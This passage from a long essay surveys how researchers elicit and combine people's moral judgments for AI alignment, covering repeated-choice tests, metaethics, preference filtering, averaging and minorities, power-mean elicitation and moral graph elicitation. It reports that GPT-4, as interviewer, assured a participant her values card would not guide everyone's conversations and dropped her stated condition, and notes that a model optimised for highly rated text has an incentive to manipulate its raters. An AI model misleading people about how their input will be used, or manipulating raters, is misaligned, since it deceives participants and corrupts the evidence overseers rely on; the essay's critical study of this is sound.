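A researcher might repeat eight pairs. Two should have an obvious winner, to catch people who aren't paying attention. The other six should range from fairly easy to very close, and everyone should see the same ones. A single repeated pair isn't enough, because with 300 people the 24% in the example has a margin of error of about 5 points, nearly as large as the 6-point difference that matters. If people remember and repeat their first answers, *w* comes out too low and the study will overstate how many people changed their minds. To reduce this risk, the researcher can change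 names and other irrelevant details between sessions, as the dilemma study did, and should put plenty of other pairs between the two showings.

The third session should end by repeating the same pairs, this time with a tie allowed, because timing can't distinguish noise on a very close pair from indifference. Anyone who chooses the tie should then take the small-improvement test. A person who rejects the tie and picks the same patient as before has a weak but real preference.

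The researcher should wait until after all this to show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, because asking earlier would encourage them to be consistent for the sake of it. The researcher should also include a few false conflicts, having got each person's permission for such checks at the start. If Maria readily explains a change she never made, the researcher should trust her explanations of real changes less.

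The remedy depends on why the answers vary. Collecting more answers averages out noise, but averaging out moods takes more sessions. Indifference should be recorded as a tie. If Maria has changed her mind and can say why, her later answers should replace the earlier ones, because a model fitted to all of them would describe a view she never held.

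## Deciding whose answers count when people disagree about what is right

After several sessions, a researcher may find that Maria and her brother both give stable answers but still disagree about who should get the hospital's only kidney. If one patient is 35 with no dependants and the other is 60 and raising two grandchildren, Maria always picks the first and her brother always picks the second. Asking them again won't resolve the disagreement.

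Maria's verdict on who should get the kidney differs from a choice of film, where each person can have their own way. She is claiming that her brother, the surgeon and the patient who loses out ought to accept her verdict. Although she is the authority on what she believes, she might be wrong about who should get the kidney.

### What could make a moral answer wrong

Realists hold that some moral judgments are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, Maria's answer is evidence about the right allocation, as a witness's statement is evidence about a crime, so her reliability matters. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 how strongly a majority's accuracy depends on the reliability of the individuals in the group. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to about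 2%.

Averaging works well for some questions. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) recalls Francis Galton's 1907 report that people's guesses of an ox's weight averaged very close to the true figure. It calls treating morality the same way a category error, since an ox has a single weight that anyone can check. Even if moral questions have right answers too, as a realist could reply, nobody can check the answer to the kidney decision, so nobody knows whether people judge such questions correctly 60% of the time or 40%. Their errors may also lean the same way. The paper's example is prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe, so a larger sample there would measure the prejudice more precisely but not correct it.

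Relativists think a moral judgment is right or wrong relative to the standards of a person or a society, so the researcher has to say whose standards the study is about. If each person's own standards decide the matter, Maria and her brother can disagree and both be right, so their answers don't settle the hospital's policy. If their society's standards decide it, anyone who rejects those standards is mistaken by definition. A problem with this second option is that it implies people who campaigned against slavery while their society widely accepted it were wrong.

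Expressivists think that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as support for a rule, rather than describing a fact. On this view, Maria and her brother disagree the way two people sharing a car do when they want to drive to different towns. Their answers are still more than tastes. The philosopher Simon Blackburn argues that an expressivist can still say "I might be wrong", meaning roughly that her attitude might not survive improvements she would endorse.

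| Account | What Maria's answer is | What the researcher most needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | Evidence about what is right | How reliable she is, and whether people share the same errors |
| Relativist | A claim about what some set of standards requires | Whose standards apply, and whether she applies them correctly |
| Expressivist | An attitude she wants others to share | Whether she would keep it after reflection, and what would change her mind |

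In practice, these accounts agree on a lot. All three give the researcher reason to correct factual mistakes, such as the belief that patients can stay on dialysis indefinitely without harm. They also support asking respondents to explain their answers and checking whether those answers change on reflection. None of them implies that patient A should get the kidney just because 60% of respondents chose A. Even a relativist who defers to society's standards must accept that most people might misapply them in a particular case.

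The accounts differ more over whose answers deserve extra weight. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* compared the rules that health professionals and lay people considered fair in three situations. The odds of choosing prognosis, youngest first or a combination of criteria were between 1.7 and 4.7 times as high for general practitioners as for lay people. In most comparisons the doctors were less likely to choose the waiting list or the sickest first. Doctors have seen how treatments turn out, which might lead a realist to trust their answers more. But a researcher can give everyone those facts, and knowing them doesn't show that doctors are better judges of how much five years of waiting should count.

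### From what people judge to what the rule should be

Suppose 70% of a representative sample agrees with Maria. Rogowski and John (2024) point out in *Preferences as fairness judgments* that this alone doesn't establish what a health system should do, because what people think doesn't entail what anyone ought to do. Connecting the two requires a further premise, and most preference studies assume one without stating it, typically that policy should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. That premise is harmless in a survey about films, but in a survey about kidneys it is most of what the siblings disagree about.

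Legitimacy is the best candidate for the missing premise. Public health systems take people's money through taxes or compulsory insurance and decide which treatments to provide on their behalf. Someone has to set the rules before philosophers agree on what is right, and the people who live under those rules have a strong claim to a say. Rogowski and John observe that if someone challenged a public insurer's funding decision in a German court, the court would ask whether the insurer had followed the principles and procedures for legitimate decisions. It would hardly ask whether the decision had maximised health or satisfied the most preferences.

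This is a good argument, but it supports less than researchers sometimes want. It shows that public support is a reason to adopt a rule, but not that the rule is right, so Maria could lose the vote, accept the hospital's policy and still argue that it is unjust. It also supports elections and public consultations better than it supports surveys. Voters can organise, hear the other side and remove officials who ignore them. The 26 academics in the heart study and the millions of visitors to the Moral Machine website did none of these things, and nobody had given them authority over anyone else. Their answers are better treated as advice to a body that has that authority.

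### Setting some answers aside

Even a body with public authority shouldn't act on every judgment people give it. Goodin makes a well-known case for filtering in an essay on "laundering preferences", first published in 1986 and included in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*. He starts from a problem for utilitarians. If only the amount of satisfaction counts, they can't distinguish between a starving person's satisfaction in eating and his satisfaction in indulging his sadism.

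One solution is an output filter, such as a legal right, which lets hostile preferences into the calculation but blocks any result that violates the right. Goodin thinks this isn't enough, because officials insult people by counting a wish to degrade them, even if they later overrule it. He wants an input filter, which keeps such preferences out of the calculation. People could still hold and voice these preferences, but the state would take no official notice of them. His model is the rules of debate in legislatures. Members of the US Congress, for example, may not speak disparagingly of any state, and Goodin would extend this protection to citizens and groups.

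Ronald Dworkin objected that it is futile to tell legislators to ignore their constituents' prejudices, because those who obey will lose their seats. Goodin replies that his rule limits only what legislators say in the chamber, so their votes can still reflect what constituents want. He admits that this is little more than a polite fiction, but thinks that dignity depends heavily on gestures. He also suggests that majorities accept such limits partly because they want the same protection from others. He recognises that this doesn't explain why a majority would protect a permanent minority whose restraint it will never need, and thinks that only moral principle can explain that.

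The reply to Dworkin doesn't carry over to surveys, because a researcher who deletes answers changes the fitted weights and may change the policy. This gives the researcher much more power than a rule of debate gives the chair of a legislature, so the researcher needs a better source of authority.

Filters designed for preferences can also remove far too much. Dworkin wanted to exclude "external" preferences, which concern what other people get, because counting them lets some people's opinions reduce others' shares. Applied to a kidney survey, this filter would delete every answer, since Maria isn't one of the patients. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses political and moral preferences under a separate heading from external and antisocial ones. A researcher studying taste can usually keep every answer, but a study of moral judgments has to sort them by content,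 which means deciding that some moral views don't deserve to count.

The filtering is least controversial when respondents do it themselves. Goodin notes that people already launder the preferences they express in collective decisions, and the wording of a question can encourage this. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants who *should* get the kidney, not whom they would give it to, which invites them to set aside personal sympathies. If Maria's answers favour patients of her own background, the researcher can show her the pattern and let her disown it.

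The law is the next best authority. In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules for self-driving cars. According to a summary by iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre, one rule prohibits "any distinction between individuals based on personal features", such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. Traffic Technology Today reports that the commission had 14 members, including lawyers, engineers, philosophers and theologians. They couldn't claim to speak for the public, but a minister had appointed them, and that August the government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

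Whether this rule overruled the public depends on how people were asked. It conflicts with the answers of Moral Machine users, who strongly favoured the young. But when Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, about 80% chose it for children and elderly people, which is what the rule requires. The question format may have produced the apparent preference for the young, and this should be checked before concluding that the law has to protect people from public opinion.

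Researchers have the weakest claim to decide on their own what to filter out. Boerstler and colleagues described patients by features such as past serious crimes, drinking and obesity. Interviews by Keswani and colleagues showed that people disagree about whether crimes should count at all, so a researcher who drops that feature takes a side. Where the law allows a feature and the public is divided over it, researchers should include it and report the results with and without it.

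### How to remove a feature

A researcher who leaves a barred feature out of the model may not remove its influence. Suppose age mustn't count, but respondents saw each patient's age. Maria gives each year of life gained a weight of 0.10, and also favours the younger patient by 0.02 for every year of difference in age. If patients who would gain an extra year are typically two years younger, a model without age will give life gained a weight of about

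0.10 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.14

because life gained now stands in for youth. A year of waiting, with a weight of 0.20, then appears to be worth about 1.4 years of life instead of 2. The barred feature has disappeared from the formula but still affects who gets the kidney.

The researcher can avoid this by including age when fitting the model and then setting its weight to zero, which leaves the weight on life gained at 0.10. Alternatively, the researcher can hide patients' ages, which also suits Goodin's argument, since nobody has to rank people by a feature that shouldn't count. But the researcher then can't discover a prejudice that might influence answers in other ways. Neither method makes the policy neutral on age, because younger patients usually have more years to gain, so someone still has to check which patients the finished policy favours.

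Some attributes are objectionable only for some purposes. Gregory and colleagues suspect that the amount people would pay to restore a damaged habitat depends strongly on whether the cause was natural or a careless spill by a chemical company they detest. Under the US law on compensation for such damage, blame doesn't affect what the lost resource is worth, so a court should ignore this difference. A researcher predicting a public vote on the repair should include the difference, because voters won't ignore it. Gregory and colleagues suggest either leaving such an attribute out or treating it as a separate part of the total. Treating it separately is usually better, because readers can see how much it contributes and a court can subtract it.

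### Treating answers as fairness judgments

Rogowski and John think that much of the trouble comes from using surveys to find a quantity to maximise. Using the example of a fitness-tracking app that a public insurer might fund, they review the assumptions behind health preference studies. The table shows the purpose a survey would serve under each approach.

| Approach | Purpose of the survey | Main difficulty |
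|---|---|---|
| Predict choices | Find out which version of the app people would use | Says nothing about what the insurer should fund |
| Satisfy preferences | Find out which version the insured most want | Preferences may be uninformed, unstable or hostile to others |
| Maximise a good, such as health, happiness or people's opportunities | Measure how much of that good the app produces | People disagree about which good matters and how to measure it |
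| Follow principles people have agreed to | Check whether the public accepts the principles | Agreement is hard to reach |

Rogowski and John favour treating a preference as a *fairness judgment*. An adult without children might benefit more from free yoga classes, yet think it fairer to spend the money on children with severe hereditary diseases. A utility function can represent this answer, but it would be a mistake to treat the answer as a report of what benefits the person who gave it. Rogowski and John also reject averages as the basis for a rule, pointing out that an average may describe a view that nobody holds. They look instead for social value in "agreement rather than aggregation".

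Their procedure has two stages. First, representatives of patients, doctors, insurers, politicians and the public meet with experts to choose the criteria and agree on their weights. Then a survey tests whether the wider population accepts the result. If the survey conflicts with the group's weights, the group has to justify the difference, even though the survey doesn't reveal the correct weights. This guards against a group that just followed its most confident member. The group can also state in advance how large a difference it considers unimportant, and require that some proportion of the public, such as two-thirds, fall within that range.

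To see why the last step matters, suppose the group decides that a year of waiting is worth two years of life, and accepts anything from 1.5 to 2.5. In the survey, half of the respondents put it at one year and half at three. The average is exactly two, which matches the group's decision even though nobody's answer falls within the accepted range. Rogowski and John suggest using medians instead of means because a median is closer to the result of a vote. Here the median could be any number from one to three, so it wouldn't reliably expose the problem, but counting the respondents whose answers fall within the range would.

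The proposal suits moral questions better than averaging does, because it lets people answer one another's reasons. But it is untested, and Rogowski and John acknowledge that people in a weak position may consent to an unfair arrangement because the alternative is worse. A two-thirds test also doesn't help a minority of 20% unless somebody at the first meeting speaks for them. If the rule instead requires everyone's agreement, anyone who benefits from the current policy can keep it by refusing to agree.

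### What averaging does to a minority

Most computational studies average people's answers. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can turn the rankings of two or more people over three or more options into a collective ranking while meeting five conditions that all seem reasonable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging people's weights, because weights contain more information than rankings. But the size of a person's weights partly reflects how consistently they answer, so averaging raw weights gives confident people more influence than hesitant ones. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size prevents this.

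*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) applied averaging to Moral Machine data, about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton examined how averaging affects minorities. They imagined a population of two groups, each made up of identical members, and asked how often the averaged weights give the smaller group's answer when the groups disagree.

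Suppose 70% of people care only about years of life and 30% care only about waiting. If we draw each group's weights as an arrow, with life on one axis and waiting on the other, the arrows are at right angles. The average has a weight of 0.7 on life and 0.3 on waiting, so its arrow lies about 23 degrees from the majority's. When pairs of patients differ equally often in every direction, the minority's share of disputes is

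angle between average and majority / angle between the two groups = 23° / 90° ≈ 26%

which is less than its 30% share of the population. The same formula gives the results below for other levels of disagreement.

| Pairs on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 28% | 9% |
| 50% | 26% | 7% |
| 67% | 21% | 5% |
| 83% | 13% | 2% |

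So the minority loses most heavily when it disagrees most. Averaging still treats the minority better than a vote on each pair of patients would, because the majority would win every vote.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If people can report their own weights, the majority can report −0.43 on waiting and 0.90 on life, as if waiting should count *against* a patient. The average weight on waiting is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0, and the policy follows the majority's true view. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, there may be no stable outcome. Someone answering forty comparisons in an online survey is unlikely to work out how to exaggerate, but a professional association that knows the formula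 might.

One alternative is to take the median of each weight separately. This removes the incentive to lie in the two-group case, but the majority then wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. Another is to pick one person at random and use that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of deciding. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everybody else. Drawing a new person for every kidney would spread the luck more evenly over time, but similar patients would be treated differently depending on the draw.

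It isn't obvious that a minority should win its proportional share of disputes. Proportionality makes sense if the groups hold different but reasonable views and the aim is to share power fairly between them. If the 30% are hostile to Roma patients, giving them 26% of the disputes is no compromise worth having. A realist would also want to know which group is right before worrying about shares. For this reason, filtering has to come before averaging, and a study should report how each large group would fare under the combined rule. (Another approach combines values according to which ones people judge to be wiser.)

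### Asking people how to weigh winners and losers

Some disagreements are about how to combine different people's losses. Maria may want to keep total harm as low as possible, while her brother cares more about whoever suffers most. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, propose learning this rule from choices, too, instead of having the researcher assume one. They use the power mean, which combines harms *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, with known weights *w* that add up to 1:

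*M* = (*w*₁*h*₁^*p* + *w*₂*h*₂^*p* + …)^(1/*p*)

The lowest result is best. When *p* = 1, the result is the ordinary average. As *p* rises, the largest harm counts for more, and as *p* approaches infinity, only the largest harm counts.

Suppose one policy causes harms of 1 and 9 to two people, and another causes 6 to each. With equal weights, the total harm is 10 under the first policy and 12 under the second.

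| *p* | Harms of 1 and 9 | Harms of 6 and 6 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + 9) / 2 = 5 | 6 | First |
| 2 | √((1² + 9²) / 2) ≈ 6.4 | 6 | Second |

The policies tie when *p* is about 1.64, so Maria's *p* is below that if she picks the first policy and above it if she picks the second. If she picks the second, the researcher can then ask her to compare harms of 1 and 9 with harms of 7 and 7, which tie at about 2.75. If she now prefers the unequal policy, her *p* lies between 1.64 and 2.75. The same halving method finds her weight on waiting time. In Becquey and colleagues' experiments, it took at most ten questions on average and never more than 25.

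Becquey and colleagues tested the method on four language models, not on people, and the results depended on where the search began. In a scenario about disaster relief, all four models' answers came out close to minimising total harm when the search started at *p* = 1, but tended to give more weight to the worst-off when it started at infinity. Becquey and colleagues suspect that the models' answers followed whatever the early questions seemed to suggest. A search that assumes no errors could also contribute, because one stray early answer can rule out the true value. Anyone who uses the method with people should start the search at *p* = 1 for half of them and at infinity for the other half, and use a response model that allows for mistakes.

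Some evidence suggests that people care about both the total harm and the harm to the worst-off person. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, 68 participants chose between harming one person severely and harming several people less severely but more in total. They chose to harm the group 59% of the time. That rate would have been 0% if they had cared only about the total, and 100% if they had cared only about the worst-off person. On average, they accepted about 68 extra seconds of total harm to spare the individual.

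The power mean could also combine the objections of groups that disagree about a policy. If a policy places a burden of 1 on a 70% majority and 9 on a 30% minority, it ties with a policy that places a burden of 6 on both groups when *p* is about 3, compared with 1.64 when the harms of 1 and 9 had equal weight. Protecting a smaller group therefore requires a stronger concern for the worst-off. The researcher would also have to decide which objections count as burdens, since otherwise a bigot's distress at equal treatment could be counted as a burden of 9.

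If Maria's choices imply a *p* of 1 and her brother's imply a *p* of 3, the researcher needs another rule to combine them, and people asked for that rule may disagree about it too. At some point, someone with the authority to decide has to choose a rule. The researcher can make that choice easier by identifying any policy that is best for every *p* from 1 to 3, because the siblings can both accept it without agreeing on *p*.

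## Moral graph elicitation and how to judge whether a method worked

A researcher could ask people which sibling has the wiser value instead of combining the siblings' weights. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces moral graph elicitation, a method built around this question for deciding how a language model should respond to difficult requests.

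Moral graph elicitation follows Taylor in defining values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with a close friend may want one that is open and one that suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects what she cares about. The method records a value as a list of things to pay attention to, because a single word can cover different values. Two people may both value honesty, while one attends to the limits of her evidence and the other to whether her words feel true to herself.

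### Following one answer

Participants first choose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and a third user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 then interviews the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

One participant answered that the girl shouldn't have an abortion, because life is sacred to God and abortion is murder. The team's software rated this the most ideological answer to the abortion question. GPT-4 asked for a personal experience instead of arguing. The participant recalled thinking she was pregnant in college, and said she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She remembered how scared she had been and, looking back, felt she hadn't fully considered the outcome. She now thinks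 about how others would feel and looks to the Bible for guidance.

GPT-4 then showed her a *values card* titled "Religious Adherence". Under this card, ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs and attend to situations where those beliefs guide the user's decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them. She accepted the card for Christian users only, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. She still refused. When GPT-4 asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT, she said yes, but again only with fellow Christians. GPT-4 thanked her for submitting the card, which did not include her condition that it apply only to Christians.

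Participants then compare values by reading three short stories, also written by GPT-4, each about someone who used to follow one value and now follows another. The paper's example, from the homework question, uses the cards "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity". GPT-4 first describes both values as really being about achievement and personal growth, then explains why curiosity serves that purpose better. In the finished story, a person worn out by routines becomes absorbed in astronomy and realises that curiosity works better than force.

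Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues use "wiser" to mean that someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that context. The new value may clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it with other concerns. If enough participants agree, the software draws an arrow from discipline to curiosity, labelled with the context, "when motivation is an issue". The values and arrows together form the moral graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's first report on the trial, explains that the software discards an arrow if a substantial minority would point it the other way, or if the answers are too mixed.

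Finally, the software finds the leading values with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. Each value passes most of its score along its arrows to the values people judged wiser. In a simplified version, every value starts with 1 point and passes on 85% of its total. Suppose three values have arrows to A, and A has an arrow to D.

Score of A = 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55

Score of D = 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 ≈ 4.02

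D leads although A has more arrows, because D also benefits from the judgments that favoured A. Counting those judgments towards D assumes that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues think this assumption holds for at least one step but needs more research. If seven values had arrows to A, the formula would give A 6.95 and D 6.91, so A would win even though people judged D wiser.

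The participant began by saying that the girl must not have an abortion. The participant's card ended up in a branch of the graph about religion, where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that value, ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience.

### The trial and its six criteria

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people who resembled the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, 97% produced a card, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking.

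The trial's other headline figure, 89%, is reported in four different ways. According to the paper's description of the survey, participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their own was in a fair position. An appendix says instead that 89% of those whose value lost endorsed the winner ahead of their own. The abstract says that 89% thought the final graph was fair, and *Full-Stack Alignment* later reported that 89% found both the process and the output fair. Only the first version matches the question as described. The appendix's version is a different claim because someone can accept that her value lost fairly and still think the winning value is worse.

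The paper proposes six criteria for judging any set of values intended to guide an AI system.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | It is clear which value applies where, and what behaviour fits it | Arrows name a context, and cards list what to attend to |
| Generalisable | Values carry over to new situations | Participants chose cards written for other questions as often as cards written for their own |
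| Scalable | Adding participants produces wiser values | A value common among women with relevant experience rose in the ranking |
| Robust | Outsiders can't easily manipulate the result | People with ideological first answers felt just as well represented |
| Legitimate | The people affected recognise and endorse the values | 89.1% felt well represented |
| Auditable | People can trace how the result came about | Winning values lead back to individual interviews |

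Klingefjord and colleagues argue that existing approaches fail at least one criterion. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses comparisons from a small group of paid raters, and it is hard to tell which values those comparisons reflect. Constitutional AI trains a model with a short list of written principles, which are often too vague to settle a case. A collective version lets the public propose and vote on the principles through Pol.is, an online platform, but this can produce statements such as "The AI should be fun."

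The team's only experimental comparison was with the collective version. It ran two Pol.is exercises with 300 people each, one asking for rules for a chatbot in general and the other for rules for answering the abortion question. Moral graph elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question. But its participants had a long conversation with an attentive interviewer, while the others submitted and voted on short comments. People might feel well represented after such a conversation even if their card were poor. Giving some participants, chosen at random, somebody else's card at the end would show how much of the satisfaction comes from the card.

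The evidence for generalisability can also be read another way. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own question and 38.3% of those from the other two. The cards may express values deep enough to apply to abortion, homework and rioters' weapons alike, or they may be too general to distinguish between these situations, which would count against the claim that they are fine-grained. The software had picked cards similar to each participant's own, so the test left out many of the cards least likely to carry over to other questions.

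To test scalability, the team found 60 interviews in which someone mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of these interviews, or about 13. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as the team added more participants' judgments, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This result covers only one value on one question. Calling it an expert value assumes that experience of the decision is the expertise that matters most, which the participant who called abortion murder would dispute.

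### Who writes the value, and who finds it wiser

An interviewer can influence the standard it is supposed to record, and here the interviewer also drafts the card. "Loyalty" and "blessing" appear nowhere in the participant's answers. They may have come from GPT-4 or from an earlier participant, because the software reuses an existing card if it finds one that expresses the same value. In a later check, 95% of people said the shared card represented them well. The card also leaves out the participant's concern for how others would feel and her belief that abortion kills someone with a soul.

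Klingefjord and colleagues would reply that the interview worked as intended, because it replaced a slogan with something she had used in her own life, and that a model that serves everyone can't give every user her verdict on abortion. That is reasonable, but she also uses "life is sacred" as a standard for judging actions, including one she nearly took herself, and many people who reject her conclusion about abortion share some version of it. A method that classes this standard as ideology will overstate how much people agree.

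A separate problem is that GPT-4 assured her her card wouldn't guide conversations with everyone, when the team's stated aim was a single model that people across ideological groups would consider wise. A participant who understood this might have insisted on her condition.

The word "wiser" can also hide disagreement about what a value is for. Discipline and curiosity compete only if they serve the same purpose, and GPT-4 supplies that purpose. A parent might value discipline because children should keep their commitments, whether or not they achieve more by it. For that parent, moving to curiosity means giving up one concern for another. Klingefjord and colleagues call such a move a "shift in focus" and don't want it to count as a gain in wisdom, but GPT-4 has already described it as a gain in the story.

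A researcher could test this by showing half the participants the reverse story, in which someone follows his curiosity from hobby to hobby, finishes nothing, and finally learns to stick to a routine. If most of them think he became wiser too, the arrow reflects the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

The Institute reports that out of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, it dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. It doesn't say how many it dropped for having answers that were too mixed. Each arrow also has few votes. Five hundred people judged three stories each, making 1,500 judgments. Even if all of these had concerned arrows in the final graph, its 100 arrows would average only 15 each. If 12 out of 15 people agree, the true share in the population could be anywhere from about 55%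 to 93%.

Participants also judged the process without seeing a model trained on its results. The Institute itself expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike. Under *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a post announcing the paper, one reader asked how the results change when the team varies the process, which is the right question to ask about GPT-4's part in it. The same discussion raised the problem that a model heavily optimised for text that people rate highly on some value has an incentive to manipulate the raters, however well the value is described.

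Klingefjord's *Wise AI* proposed the next step, a four-to-six-month project to generate training data, fine-tune an open model and have crowd workers evaluate it. The final report on the grant page gives no results and says only that other sources completed the funding.

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which shares three authors with the moral graph paper, presents the method as an early example of a *thick model of value*, a representation that restricts what can count as a value and how values relate to one another, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. Preference rankings and plain text lack this structure. For example, if a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" doesn't settle whether the system should give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas behind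 them.

The proposal describes four ways to add structure to a model of values. The first is to limit what values can be about, for instance by excluding criteria that merely serve some further end, such as acquiring wealth. The second is to require a connection to real practices or situations in which people came to hold the value. The third is to check whether a value is useful from many points of view, as honesty is. The fourth is to check whether it improves on another value by correcting an error or reconciling a conflict. Moral graph elicitation uses the first and fourth most directly.

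A thick model makes some of the researcher's assumptions visible, which is an advantage over a ranking that mixes moral commitments with habits and social pressure. But its restrictions on what counts as a value are less neutral than the comparison with grammar suggests. Someone has to decide whether "life is sacred" is a value or a slogan, and in the trial that decision depended largely on the instructions given to GPT-4.

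*Full-Stack Alignment* acknowledges that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. It also warns that after a long dialogue with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. The paper raises this as an objection to plain text, but it also applies to an interview that ends in a values card. The paper lists how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open question.

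### What a test could show

None of the six criteria directly measures whether a card describes the participant's value correctly. When software predicts Maria's taste in films, we can roughly check the prediction against her later behaviour, and her satisfaction matters a lot because the film was for her.

For values, a researcher has to separate the question of whether the study described Maria's standards correctly from the question of whether she ought to hold them. Evidence can answer the first, though less easily than for films, because Maria rarely allocates kidneys. Purchases, clicks and later satisfaction can't answer the second. Patient A's family, for example, will be grateful for the kidney whether or not A should have received it.

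The available tests address the first question. *Predictive validity* is how well a measure predicts other things it should predict. *Construct validity* is whether it measures the concept it is meant to measure. Researchers judge this from the overall pattern of evidence, including how the measure relates to other measures.

### Predicting answers and comparing methods

The simplest test of predictive validity is to withhold some answers and try to predict them. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) used this test with participants who had played a role-playing game about privacy. A few days after the game, they answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code to get a discount. A language model had predicted their answers from records of the game, using instructions and materials drawn from anthropology. The researchers compared it with one version that lacked the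 anthropological material and another that was given only the participants' own accounts. Such comparisons are a good way to find out what each part of a method contributes.

A prediction score means little without a baseline for comparison. Suppose Maria agrees with the majority in eight cases out of ten. Software can score 80% by always predicting the majority's answer, without knowing anything about her. If it used her values card instead, it might get her two unusual answers right and two of the others wrong, which also gives 80%. The researcher should therefore report accuracy separately for the cases where she departs from the majority. Luck also has a large effect with only ten questions, since someone tossing a coin gets seven or more right about 17% of the time.

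Even if the software predicts Maria's answers very accurately, that doesn't show it has found a value, because the predictions may rest on a bias that she would disown. Such predictions are acceptable if the aim is to forecast her answers, but not if the hospital wants a policy that she could defend.

Another approach is to measure the same thing in two ways. The human part of *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave people a 40-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten values, then 120 everyday scenarios in which each choice expressed a value. It then compared each value's questionnaire score with how often people chose that value in the scenarios. The formats differ enough that a quirk of one is unlikely to reappear in the other.

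However, people's value profiles tend to be similar, so the methods would agree somewhat even if they revealed nothing about individuals. If Maria's questionnaire correlates at 0.60 with her own choices and 0.55 with her brother's, nearly all of the agreement comes from what the siblings have in common. Comparing each person's questionnaire with random strangers' choices would show how much of the agreement is specific to that person.

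If the methods disagree, the test doesn't show which one is wrong. Perhaps neither is, because a questionnaire about life priorities and a choice between two patients can measure different things. Agreement is only slightly easier to interpret. Two interviews conducted by the same language model might produce the same card because of the model's own tendencies, so one of the methods should not use that model.

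### Changing what should matter and what should not

A good measure responds to changes that matter by the person's own standards, and only to those. If Maria cares about years of life, her answers should change when patient B stands to gain 30 years instead of 10, but not when the researcher swaps the patients' names or uses a different interviewer.

People disagree about what should matter, so the best available standard is each respondent's own list. In their kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues asked respondents which features should count and which should not.

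A researcher could test whether the excluded features still influence people's answers. If Maria says that obesity shouldn't count, the researcher can show her a pair in which patient A is obese, and later the same pair with patient B obese instead. The retest studies found that some answers change even when the pair doesn't, so the researcher should also repeat other pairs unchanged for comparison. If 14% of answers change on the unchanged pairs and 30% change when obesity is switched from one patient to the other, obesity is influencing people who said it shouldn't.

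The result doesn't settle whether to go by Maria's stated rule or her answers. With films, the researcher could just record that the feature affects which ones she picks.

The equivalent changes are easy to make for moral graph elicitation. Telling participants that the girl isn't religious should affect which cards they think apply. Replacing GPT-4 with another model, or reversing the direction of a story, shouldn't affect which value wins. If either does, the graph partly reflects how the software behaves.

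### Endorsement and the perceived-alignment scale

Because of choice blindness, asking people whether a card represents them is a weak test. *AI and My Values* (2026) used a stricter one. After chatting with an AI system, participants saw four unlabelled AI-generated responses to each of five value-laden scenarios and rated how much each was "like me" from 1 to 6. They also made three blind choices between charts of different value profiles. Someone guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so the test is weak evidence about any one person but can be informative across a large group. The interviewers also asked about the difference between values and voice, because a response can seem "like me" when it copies a person's tone but gets their priorities wrong.

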